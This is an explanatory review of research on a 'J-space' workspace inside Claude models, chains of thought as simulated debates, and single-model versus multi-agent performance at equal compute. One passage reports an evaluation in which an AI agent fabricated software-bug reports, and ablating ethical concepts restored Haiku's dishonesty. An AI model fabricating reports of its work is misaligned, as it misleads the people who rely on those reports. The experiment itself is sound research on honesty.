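Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They started from the idea that people can usually put into words whatever has entered their workspace, so they searched for the parts of a model's internal vectors that make it more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later.

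Their tool uses the Jacobian, a table of small effects. Suppose a researcher raises one number in a token's vector at layer *l* by 0.01, and one number in the final layer's vector rises by 0.02. The table's entry for that pair is 2. A table from a single text would mix up what the vector generally does with what this text happens to use it for, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 texts:

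*J*ₗ = mean of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)

Here *h*(*l*, *t*) is the vector at layer *l* and token position *t*. The mean covers every position *t*, every position *t*′ from *t* onwards, and all the texts. The lens then reads any vector *h* from layer *l*:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*J*ₗ*h*))

*J*ₗ converts the vector into the final layer's representation, norm rescales it, and *W*, the model's usual last step, scores every token in the vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of the words that this vector, on average, makes the model more likely to produce.

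The same calculation gives each token a direction. Adding that direction to a vector makes the model more likely to output the token. A vocabulary has more tokens than a vector has numbers, so combinations of these directions could produce almost any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the vectors formed by adding a few of these directions, usually 25 at most, in non-negative amounts.

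An older method, the logit lens, applies *W* directly to the middle layers, as if every layer represented information the way the final layer does. It finds much of the same structure but produces mostly noise in earlier layers, where the Jacobian lens still recovers words. However, the Jacobian lens can only identify concepts that are single tokens, so *blackmail* shows up as *black*.

### What happens when researchers change the contents

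Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows *spider* in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. To test whether this was just a by-product of reasoning elsewhere, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the *spider* and *ant* directions the vectors contained, then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. The answer changed to "6".

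On 50 questions with a hidden step like this, the swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the hidden step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, so the model seems to use the hidden step to work out the answer. This makes it less likely that the *spider* direction worked only because it contained a bit of "8".

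The researchers also built a fuller representation of each hidden step, without using the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it gave the matching answer for 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so for 28%, and for only 6% when the team stopped the remainder from putting the concept back into the J-space. This is the best evidence that the J-space helps produce the answers rather than just displaying the computation behind them.

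To test for broadcast, the team replaced *France* with *China*. That one edit changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. Of 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and number words, 76 gave the right new answer, rising to 101 when the team doubled the edit's strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. Sonnet may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them. The broadcast is real but unreliable, at least when researchers use this tool to control it.

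Some tasks ignored the J-space altogether. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet passages in Spanish and swapped *Spanish* for *French*:

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
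| Say whether the language changes partway (it does) | Yes | Yes |

All five tasks depend on the passage's language, but only the first three used the J-space's record of it. Global workspace theory predicts this kind of division, because well-practised skills should run without the workspace.

In a broader test, the team removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position across a band of layers, excluding those for words the model was likely to say next. Performance barely changed on five of the fourteen tasks: a multiple-choice exam, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment and judging grammar. On seven others, the damaged Sonnet did much worse than an intact Haiku: multi-step questions, general knowledge, analogies, summaries, translation, decoding a cipher and writing sonnets. The last two tasks used the same school maths problems,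 with and without a chain of thought. The damage affected Sonnet's performance much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. The tasks don't fit that division exactly, because general knowledge questions suffered but often need only one remembered fact. All five tasks that survived let the model choose or copy its answer, while the seven that suffered made it find its own words. Some of the damage may therefore be to the model's ability to find words, since sparing the next word doesn't protect words planned for later. That can't be the whole explanation, because the maths solutions with written steps also take many words. The team says it can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

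A training experiment gives further evidence that the contents of the J-space matter. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 on what it should say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. They then tested it, without interruption, on reports about software bugs that an AI agent had fabricated. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, but rose back to 0.22 when they removed the ethical concepts that training had put into the J-space.

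### How much fits in

The J-space works like a workspace only in a middle band of layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. In earlier layers the lens mostly shows noise, and in later layers it shows the word the model is about to write.

Within the band, a typical vector contains about 25 J-space directions at above-chance strength, and together they account for less than 10% of its variation. Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory inspired the search, thought 25 looked high compared with the three or four items people can usually hold in mind. But several directions can represent one idea, as those for *whale*, *fish* and *ocean* might when a model processes text about a shark.

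The team therefore had Sonnet read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, the lens showed only about six of those read so far at any one time, and one or two in any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, nearly the whole list appeared after Sonnet had read a few words, including items it hadn't read yet, so it was evidently representing the category. When a list of animals changed to colours, most of the animals disappeared after a single colour.

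The new concepts appear to have displaced the animals, but Sonnet could also have dropped the animals because they no longer mattered. Giving Sonnet two tasks at once provides better evidence of limited capacity. It could keep two concepts in mind while copying a sentence, but had trouble doing multi-step arithmetic while also thinking about something else. Dehaene and Naccache call the loss moderate and say it's still unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

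The model's wiring also suits a broadcast. Layers in the middle band amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) adds that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components connect to J-space directions as to ordinary patterns. A small group of attention mechanisms copies J-space content from one token to later ones. To test these mechanisms, Gurnee and colleagues planted a concept such as *lightning* while the model read a question about whether it had noticed an implanted thought. Sonnet named the concept 54% of the time, but only 9% after the team switched off these mechanisms. Switching off the same number of random mechanisms did not lower the rate.

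A transformer has a separate J-space at every token, unlike the Blums' machine and Goyal's network, which each have a single shared store. Attention can retrieve information from any earlier J-space. The limit applies to what the model can hold at a single position, so the model doesn't have to fit its whole picture of a long document through the single narrow channel that the argument for a bottleneck requires.

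### Two countries in one word

The closest test of competition used a word that was partly one country and partly another. A model begins with a fixed vector for each token, its embedding. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", Gurnee and colleagues filled the gap with a mixture of two embeddings:

(1 − *α*) *e*_B + *α* *e*_A

The word is country B when *α* is 0, country A when *α* is 1, and neither in between. The experiment used sixteen pairs of countries in forty sentences and measured, at each layer, how far the vector lay along the line from B to A.

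In the early layers, the vector changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at some value of *α*. At the most ambiguous mixture, the vector was close to A for some sentences and close to B for others, with few in between.

*The Ignition Index* (2026) has a formula for this kind of sharpness. It gives the chance that a stimulus of strength *s* enters the workspace as

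*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*s* − *s*₀)))

where *s*₀ is the threshold and *β* sets the steepness. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the strength rises from 0.4 to 0.6. With *β* = 5, the chance rises gently from 38% to 62%. With *β* = 50, it jumps from under 1% to over 99%. Sonnet's early layers behave like the first case and its middle layers like the second, if depth in the network can stand in for time in the brain. *The Ignition Index* calls that substitution principled but imperfect.

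The experiment shows that one interpretation wins, but not that two modules proposed the interpretations, because the researchers mixed them into a single word. It is also unclear whether the interpretations were competing for a place in the J-space, because the whole vector settled on one country, including the more than 90% that lies outside the J-space. The part inside the J-space did switch a little sooner.

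The comparison with ignition in the brain has another weakness. The brain's two groups of responses come from the same stimulus, but Sonnet's came from different sentences, because a model produces the same vectors each time it gets the same input. Perhaps the surrounding words play the same role as the brain's momentary state, but nobody has shown that they do.

A sharp choice also fits theories without a workspace. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) points out that in predictive processing, where the brain constantly guesses the causes of its input, the most probable guess becomes the conscious one, with no separate threshold to cross. *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (2026) found sudden commitments in a looped model that had never seen human language. After the paper adjusted for how close the calculation already was to a decision, 268 of 274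 jumps were larger than 90% of ordinary steps. The jumps happened where the hidden calculation turned into a definite answer, and the paper found no evidence of a workspace in the stronger sense. Any system that has to give a definite answer may switch abruptly at some point.

Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a better test would be to show the model an image at gradually increasing contrast. If the theory holds, the early layers should respond increasingly strongly while the J-space switches on all at once. They added the country experiment to their commentary after the first draft but kept their verdict that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

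Another experiment bears on conflict inside the model. The text implied France through croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name a different country. Removing *France* from the early part of the middle band made the model wrongly answer France about five times as often, though it could still name France when asked to. So the J-space helps to suppress a strong default response, which a system with rival processes would need to do.

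In the other experiment, Gurnee and colleagues made Sonnet begin its answer with its less preferred of two options. The word *BUT* appeared strongly in the J-space, yet in 88% of cases Sonnet still argued for the option it had been given. In the Blums' machine only one item is on the stage at a time, whereas here an objection was present and presumably available to the rest of the network, but made no visible difference to the answer.

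### Missing modules and missing loops

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that Sonnet has the full architecture of global workspace theory. They found no separate specialised processors outside the J-space, and they don't know whether the competition they saw resembles ignition. They also haven't found the mechanism that determines what enters the J-space. This last gap matters most here, because the competing-module view is largely a claim about how contents compete to enter the workspace.

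The broadcast also runs in only one direction, from lower layers to higher ones, so within a single pass layer 70 can't send anything back to layer 20. Attention lets later tokens use what layer 70 computed, but only in the layers above it. The lower layers receive the result only if the model outputs it as a token, which becomes input for the next pass. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, far less than a vector of several thousand numbers can carry.

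In the brain, loops between distant regions can sustain a thought. Dehaene and Naccache consider the absence of such loops in language models a key difference, but they see two partial substitutes. Successive layers can replace successive steps in a loop, and writing text creates a slower loop. These substitutes may be good enough for intelligence, although a long exchange has to go through the text.

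The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has criticised the use of the word "workspace". According to *anthropic's global workvibes theory*, he thinks that Anthropic dropped most of global workspace theory's requirements except those that come with being able to report something, that the older logit lens had already revealed much of the structure, and that Anthropic drew the boundaries of the middle band after seeing the data.

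The first objection is partly right. The team selected directions for their effect on words, so it's unsurprising that those directions affect what the model reports. But the method didn't guarantee that swapping *Spanish* for *French* would change the author and leave the fluent Spanish alone. The second objection counts against the novelty of the lens more than against the finding, which is more credible if two methods agree on it. The third objection is true of the upper boundary. The lower boundary has some independent support, because the vectors in the country experiment, measured without the lens, began to commit at the same depth.

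*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* takes the more practical position that the J-space has picked out something significant inside models, whether or not it is like a global workspace. Other people can check this, since Anthropic released its code. Anthropic also published invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. In them, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model.

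### Whether larger models have a better workspace

If scaling produced an ever better workspace, designers would have little reason to build one. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the J-space changes with model size. It was already there after pretraining, before Anthropic had trained the model to act as an assistant, so ordinary text prediction is enough to produce one. The swaps worked less often in Haiku than in the larger models, which were also better at bringing a concept to mind on request, but three or four models of unpublished size are too few to establish a trend.

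Two studies from November 2026 add a little evidence. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) compared 23 open language models with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. It measured whether different models arrange their word directions in the same pattern, so that two words with similar effects in one model also have similar effects in another. On a scale from 0 for unrelated patterns to 1 for matching ones, models from different developers averaged 0.50 in the first layers and 0.78 in the late ones. Agreement rose with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off.

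So models converge on a common code for words at a size far below that of any leading model. A common code is useful for broadcasting, but Murphy and Brostow didn't measure how much the workspace holds or how well it selects, and both could keep improving long after the code has settled. Some of the agreement also has little to do with the middle of the network, since the models' final word scores alone gave 0.64.

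Huang and Wang extended the lens to models that process images as well as text. The question affected which concepts from a picture became accessible. Asking about colour brought up a different set from asking about the object. Concepts became readable early in training, but the models learned to select the relevant ones reliably only later. Huang and Wang saw the same general abilities in several families and sizes of model, though the internal organisation differed. This suggests that a workspace-like function doesn't depend on one particular size or layout, but it leaves open whether a model a hundred times larger would have a better one.

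### Arguments in the chain of thought

Writing out the steps protected Sonnet's performance at maths when its J-space was damaged, so a chain of thought can do part of a workspace's job. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose that a chain of thought also contains rival voices. They argue that reasoning models do well by simulating a conversation between people with different personalities and expertise, and that longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the improvement.

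The researchers tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and four ordinary chat models on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects. One of the chat models, DeepSeek-V3, shares a base model with DeepSeek-R1, and another, Qwen-2.5-32B, shares one with QwQ-32B. The models in each pair have the same number of parameters and differ mainly in their later training.

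Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted instances of four behaviours in every chain of thought. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often they appeared in the reasoning models after adjusting for length.

| Behaviour | R1 compared with V3 | QwQ compared with Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking and answering questions | +35 | +46 |
| Shifting perspective | +21 | +38 |
| Reconciling views | +19 | +34 |
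| Conflict between perspectives | Not among the listed differences | +29 |

The gap in the last row is a problem because conflict is the behaviour most like competition. An announcement quoted in *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* described the rates as "hundreds to thousands of percent higher" than in ordinary chains of thought. Percentages that large are easy to get when the ordinary models rarely show these behaviours.

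The chat models' rates were equally low at 8 billion and 671 billion parameters, so size alone does not produce this style of reasoning.

Gemini also estimated how many voices each chain contained, filled in a short personality questionnaire for each voice and assigned every token to one of them. It found five voices in the chain for one chemistry problem, including a sceptical checker and one that recalled similar reactions. The voices in R1 and QwQ differed from one another more in agreeableness and emotional stability than those in the chat models did, but less in conscientiousness.

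Kim and colleagues tested whether Gemini could do this reliably, using 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true number (0.86). It assigned 82% of tokens to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four.

However, every one of those debates had at least two speakers, so the test can't show how often Gemini would count several voices in text by one person. Someone working alone on a hard problem also writes "wait, that can't be right" and tries another approach. The obvious control would be a mathematician's private notes. If Gemini counted four personalities in those, its count for R1 would mean much less.

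### Making the model say "Oh!"

Kim and colleagues also intervened in the internals of an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1. They used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features and picked one that responds to words like "Oh!", which people use in conversation to show surprise or realisation. The model then played Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

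Strengthening the feature raised accuracy on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%, and pushing it the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening it also increased all four conversational behaviours and activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise. This is a large effect from one feature, and it shows that the conversational style has some effect on performance.

It's much less clear that simulated people are responsible. If the benefit came from conversation in general, other conversational features should help a lot too, but randomly chosen ones beat random non-conversational features by only about four points. The "Oh!" feature may do something more specific, such as making the model stop and look again. It added nearly six checks of the result per puzzle, along with more backtracking, and repeatedly trying and checking combinations helps solve Countdown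 puzzles.

Kim and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. In their statistical model, the direct path from the feature to accuracy had a coefficient of 0.228, compared with 0.066 for the path through checking, backtracking and two similar habits. But the direct path includes any effect that wasn't captured by their counts of those four habits, so it would also include effects through habits they didn't count or counted badly.

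### Debate under training

The reinforcement-learning experiments address a better question, whether a model starts to argue with itself without being rewarded for it. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model with no chat training, on Countdown. Correct answers counted for 90% of the reward and correct formatting for 10%. Over 250 steps, accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58%, while questions and conflicts between approaches became steadily more common. By step 120 the model had begun to use "we" in its chain of thought, and Gemini identified two voices, one methodical and one that preferred trial and error.

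Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160, then declined as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them. Reconciliation hardly increased. The voices didn't need to settle their differences in this puzzle, since an approach either reached the target or failed. They competed in a sense, but simple arithmetic was enough to determine which approach worked. The Blums' modules need their system of bids for questions where no such check exists.

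The team then tested whether training models on dialogue before reinforcement learning helps. They trained some models on solutions written as conversations between characters, and others on solutions to the same problems written in a single voice.

| Model and training step | Dialogue first | Single voice first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
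| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

Dialogue clearly helped these models learn faster, and the advantage carried over to a different task, spotting false political headlines. But the Qwen model that had been trained on neither kind of solution eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogue. All of these models have about 3 billion parameters, and the leading models of late 2026, which have had far more reinforcement learning, may no longer gain anything from dialogue.

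### From several voices to several processes

Even if Gemini identified every voice correctly, a single set of weights generates them all, and a model can write about rivals without running separate rival processes. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the text simulates a group or a single mind imagining a group.

A stronger test would use He and Wu's transplant to replace one voice's suggestion with one from another puzzle and see how the later voices respond. Researchers could also apply the Jacobian lens just before the model changes direction. If the losing idea and its replacement were both present, each supported by its own line of reasoning, that would be real evidence of competition. If the new idea appeared only after the old one had failed, the model would just be trying ideas in sequence, which doesn't require modules.

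The two lines of research cover different parts of the competing-module picture:

| Part of the picture | Inside the network | In the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised modules | Not found | Different styles and topics, but one set of weights |
| Rivals active at the same time | Several contents at once; their sources are unknown | Not shown; the voices take turns |
| Limited capacity | Yes, at each token | Not tested |
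| Competition for entry | One reading of an ambiguous word wins | Approaches replace each other in the text |
| Broadcast | Yes, to higher layers and later tokens | Later steps can read earlier ones |
| Better performance | Removing J-space content damages many tasks | Gains on puzzles, for disputed reasons |

Sonnet 4.5 acquired its broadcast through ordinary training, without anyone designing a workspace, so adding one to a similar model may duplicate something it already has. Modules with different knowledge, and a way to choose between them when no calculation can settle the matter, would add more.

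## One model against several at equal cost

Whether extra modules are worth having depends on what else the same computation could achieve. Suppose five agents each write 2,000 tokens about a problem, read one another's answers and vote, and they beat a single model that wrote 2,000 tokens. The team may have won because it had five points of view or because it wrote 10,000 tokens, since a single model also tends to do better when it can write more. Giving both sides the same amount of computation removes the second explanation.

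Researchers measure computing resources in different ways, and the choice of measure can change which system does better in a comparison. If every call is the same length, ten calls to a model with 7 billion parameters take about as much computation as one call to a model with 70 billion, but a study that counts calls would treat the small model as using ten times as much. Other studies count thinking tokens, total parameters or estimated time on the chips.

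It also matters who is on each side:

- One model spends the whole budget on its own answer.
- Copies of one model share the budget and differ only in their instructions, inputs or random choices.
- Heterogeneous models share the budget, each with its own weights and training.
- An ideal selector looks at the answers from several models and always picks the best. Nobody can build one, because it has to know the right answer already, but it shows the most that choosing between those answers could achieve.

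A win for copies is weak evidence for specialised modules, since one model can take all their turns itself.

### The argument from information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to expect one model to win. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single model has in front of it, and *M* the messages that agents write after reading *C*. The messages come from *C*, so they can't contain anything about *Y* that *C* lacks:

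*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

*I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. From this result, called the data processing inequality, it follows that the best possible error rate is at least as low with *C* as with *M*. Anyone who has *C* can write the same messages and apply the team's rule for turning them into an answer, making exactly the same errors, and they may also find a better rule.

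The proof assumes that the single model makes perfect use of its context, but real models miss things in long or messy inputs. Tran and Kiela represent this with a damaged version of *C*. The messages can contain more information about the answer than the damaged version, so a team can outperform a single model if dividing the work helps its members pick up what the single model would miss.

The argument has two other limits. First, it concerns the information available about the answer, not the computation needed to find it. A sudoku puzzle fully determines its solution, so *C* contains all the information about *Y* from the start. But the inequality doesn't include the budget, so we can't use it to predict which system will solve the puzzle sooner. Second, the argument requires the messages to depend on the answer only through *C*. A model trained on different data can add facts from its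 own weights, so the argument applies to copies of one model but not to heterogeneous models.

### Equal caps on thinking

The experiments used questions from two tests, FRAMES and MuSiQue, that require several facts in sequence. Tran and Kiela ran four models, each alone and in five kinds of team made up of copies of itself, and gave the single model and the teams the same cap on thinking tokens. In a sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps and workers solve them in turn. In a team with roles, two solvers work alongside a fact finder and a sceptic. In a debate team, agents answer separately and then criticise each other. In the fourth design, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers. It leaves out the fifth design, parallel subtasks, which did worse than the single model at every cap but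 the lowest.

| Cap on thinking tokens | One model | Sequential | Roles | Debate | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With a cap of 100 tokens, neither the single model nor the teams can reason usefully. At higher caps the single model leads, mostly because it needs fewer tokens to perform as well. It does about as well with 1,000 tokens as the better teams do with 5,000, and at 10,000 three of the teams have nearly caught up.

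These budgets are caps, and the single model generally used less of its allowance. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a cap of 1,000, the sequential team wrote about twice as much visible thinking as the single model and still did worse on MuSiQue. Comparing the two at equal caps therefore understates the single model's advantage there.

With a cap of 5,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, scored 47.0% on MuSiQue in a debate and 41.9% alone. But a single Gemini scored 45.5% under the same cap when it first had to list possible readings of the question and choose between them. Most of debate's advantage may therefore have come from thinking longer.

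A single model and a team fail on partly different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, both answered 265 of 1,175 MuSiQue questions correctly, while only the single model was right on another 124 and only the sequential team on another 72. Choosing the right system for every question would have raised the score from the single model's 33.1% to 39.2%. Where only the team succeeded, its thinking had covered about twice as many people, places and things. On other questions, its thinking drifted away from the question. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single model got right, the team's thinking included the correct answer but its final answer did not.

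Tran and Kiela also deliberately damaged the context, using Qwen3-30B and a cap of 1,000 tokens. The single model stayed ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential team was clearly better at 70%. Blanking out 70% of the tokens had a similar effect. The single model kept its lead when they added irrelevant sentences, a much more common problem than having most of the words scrambled. The experiment confirms that teams can win when a single model has trouble using its context, but it doesn't show that this happens often.

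### Sixteen answers from one Llama

In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and estimated how long each method would occupy the chips. A single chain of thought scored 64.3%. With up to about 20 times as much computation, the best scores were 68.7% for sampling ten answers and taking the most common, 70.0% for a debate between four agents, and 71.4% for the layered Mixture-of-Agents design.

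The mixture behind the last figure consisted of five copies of the same Llama, so the result is not a win for five different models. Each copy wrote one answer in each of three layers, and a sixteenth call combined the answers.

The mixture's lead over repeated sampling is 27 questions in 1,000, and each score has a margin of error of about three points. The mixture also had two settings to tune, the number of agents and the number of layers, while repeated sampling had one, so it had more chances to score high by luck. Still, Wunderlich and colleagues found a similar pattern on a second set of tests and with a smaller model. Repeated sampling had also stopped improving at about ten answers, while the mixture was still improving.

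The single model used its budget differently in the two studies. Llama 3.1 isn't a reasoning model, so it can't make much use of a large budget in a single response. Having it repeatedly revise its own answer gave worse results than a single chain of thought. Tran and Kiela mostly tested models trained in long reasoning, which can try several approaches within one chain. Coordinating several copies of a model seems to help most when the model can't organise its own reasoning.

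The Llama study also contains strong evidence for larger models. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama scored below 53% in every arrangement Wunderlich and colleagues tried, even when it used more computation than the 70-billion version needed to reach 64.3% in one attempt. Small models also did little for mixed teams, presumably because they had little information that the large ones lacked. Three large Llamas in two layers scored 70.1%, while a team of three large and two small models in four layers scored 67.5%, despite the extra agents and rounds.

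### Thirty agents that count as one

In 1913 Maximilien Ringelmann published measurements of people pulling on a rope, which showed that each person contributes less as the team grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, look for a similar loss in teams of language models. They use a formula from survey statistics, where people in one household tell a pollster less than the same number of strangers. If *N* agents have an average correlation of *ρ*, they provide as much evidence as

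*N*(effective) = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. As *N* grows, this approaches 1/*ρ*. With a correlation of 0.5, even a hundred agents count as fewer than two.

In one experiment, 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B debated hard questions from the MMLU exam. The correlation between their final answers was 0.886, which made the 30 agents equivalent to only 1.12 independent ones. Mixing three model families lowered the correlation to 0.735 and raised the equivalent to 1.34 independent agents.

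These numbers measure the variety of the answers, not their quality. Thirty agents that all gave the right answer would still count as one. The prompt also made variety unlikely, because it told each agent to state its answer before its reasoning. The copies already agreed almost completely before the debate began. But they often agreed on a wrong answer. On 30% of the questions, all 30 ended up wrong, which no method of counting votes can correct.

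To see what correlation does to a vote, suppose 30 agents answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 60% of the time. With probability *ρ* they all give one shared answer, and otherwise they decide independently. An independent vote is right about 86% of the time, so the team's accuracy is

0.60*ρ* + 0.86(1 − *ρ*)

The last column shows how an ideal selector would do, since it needs only one agent to be right.

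| Correlation | Effective agents | Vote is right | At least one agent is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 86% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 78% | 88% |
| 0.735 (as in the mixed team) | 1.34 | 67% | 71% |
| 0.886 (as in the copies) | 1.12 | 63% | 65% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 60% |

The pattern also holds when errors overlap less neatly, as real ones do. Thirty highly correlated agents score three points higher than one agent but do thirty times the work. Even a perfect judge choosing among their answers could add only two more points, because the agents usually give the same answer.

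Mixing models raises the vote's accuracy from 63% to 67% in this example if the new members are as accurate as the old ones. If the members' average accuracy falls from 60% to about 57.5%, the gain disappears. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, the mixed team did worse than the team of Qwen copies, scoring 44.5% on the exam questions against 57.9%. The mixed team answered only 200 of the 724 questions, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but weaker members are the most likely reason for much of the difference.

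Independence can also make a vote less accurate. If each of 30 independent agents is right only 40% of the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority vote is right about 14% of the time. But when a question has many possible wrong answers, the errors may be spread among them, so the right answer can win with far fewer than half the votes.

The same study suggests that much of the benefit of debate comes from reconsidering an answer. As a control, Bertalanič and Fortuna had agents reconsider their own answers without seeing anyone else's. On difficult arithmetic problems, a single agent got 10.0% right, a team that debated got 26.4% and a team that only reconsidered got 28.2%. The two teams also scored nearly the same on the exam questions, although the debaters read about eleven times as many tokens. At an equal budget, reconsidering would be the better use of computation.

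### Mixing different models

In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) make the best case for combining different models. They used Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and matched teams by the number of calls. Across seven tests, 16 identical agents averaged 65.3% by voting, while two agents with different models and personas, such as a mathematician and a careful logician, averaged 67.7%.

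The mixture does slightly better with an eighth of the calls, but the comparison is biased in its favour. The score for identical agents is an average over the three models, including the weakest, while a sensible builder would use the best one.

Yang and colleagues do compare the mixture with the best single model on one test, Formal Logic. With eight agents, the mixture led by 14.28 points, or 18 of the test's 126 questions. This figure applies only to debate:

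| Eight agents with personas | Vote | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen only | 50.0% | 38.1% |
| Llama only | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Mistral only | 37.3% | 38.9% |
| All three models | 55.6% | 53.2% |

Debate lowered the Llama team's score by almost 17 points and the mixture's by only about two. Most of the mixture's 14-point lead therefore comes from the damage debate did to the scores of two single-model teams. Eight Llamas that voted without debating came within one question of the mixture that debated. If both sides use the better method, the mixture's lead shrinks to 3.2 points, or four questions.

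The table still contains good evidence for diversity. Agents from different families seem less likely to change one another's correct answers to wrong ones, and the mixture beat Llama in the vote even though Mistral was much weaker. Mixing can therefore work with unequal members, but only if the weaker ones often make different mistakes.

To explain the diminishing returns, Yang and colleagues treat a team as a number of effective channels, *K*, that each have a chance *α* of supplying any missing piece of evidence. On average, the share of the original uncertainty that remains is at most

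(1 − *α*)^*K*

If *α* is 0.3, two channels leave up to 49% of the uncertainty and four leave up to 24%. Sixteen copies that reason alike may amount to little more than one channel. The model is optimistic because it assumes that enough channels would remove all the uncertainty.

The estimated number of channels depends on how much the agents' written reasoning differs. On a science exam called ARC, using different personas raised the estimate from 1.20 to 1.35 but improved the vote by only 0.2 points. Using different models raised the estimate less, to 1.25, but improved the vote by 2.5 points. Personas probably change how a model writes more than what it knows. They still had some use, because combining them with different models gave the largest gain, about six points.

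### A scaling law with an ideal selector

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration*, extended scaling laws from single models to groups. They measured the loss of 71 open models on the same texts, found the best single models and groups at each size, and fitted a curve to each:

One model: *L* = 1.11/*P*^0.358 + 2.21

Several models: *L* = 2.02/*P*^0.350 + 1.25

*P* is the total number of parameters, in billions. At 70 billion, the formulas give a loss of 2.45 for one model and 1.71 for a group. With unlimited parameters, the group's loss would be 43% lower.

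The second formula assumes an ideal selector. For each text, it uses the loss of whichever model predicted that text best, and a system can identify that model only after seeing the text. Suppose one model gives heads a 90% chance on every toss of a fair coin and another gives tails 90%. A selector that picks the better model after each toss has a loss of 0.11. Without seeing the result first, no predictor can average below 0.69.

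How much this overstates the group's performance depends on how often the selector can switch models. The formal definition has it choose once per text, but the introduction describes a choice for every token. If it chooses once per text, a real system could come close to its loss. Averaging the probabilities that all 71 models give to a whole text adds at most ln 71, or about 4.3, to the best model's total loss, which is only 0.004 per token over 1,000 tokens. If the selector chooses at every token, it can benefit from luck a thousand times in one text, as it does with the coin, and the floor of 1.25 isn't a realistic target. A 43% reduction seems very large for a single choice per text, so the ambiguity is a serious problem.

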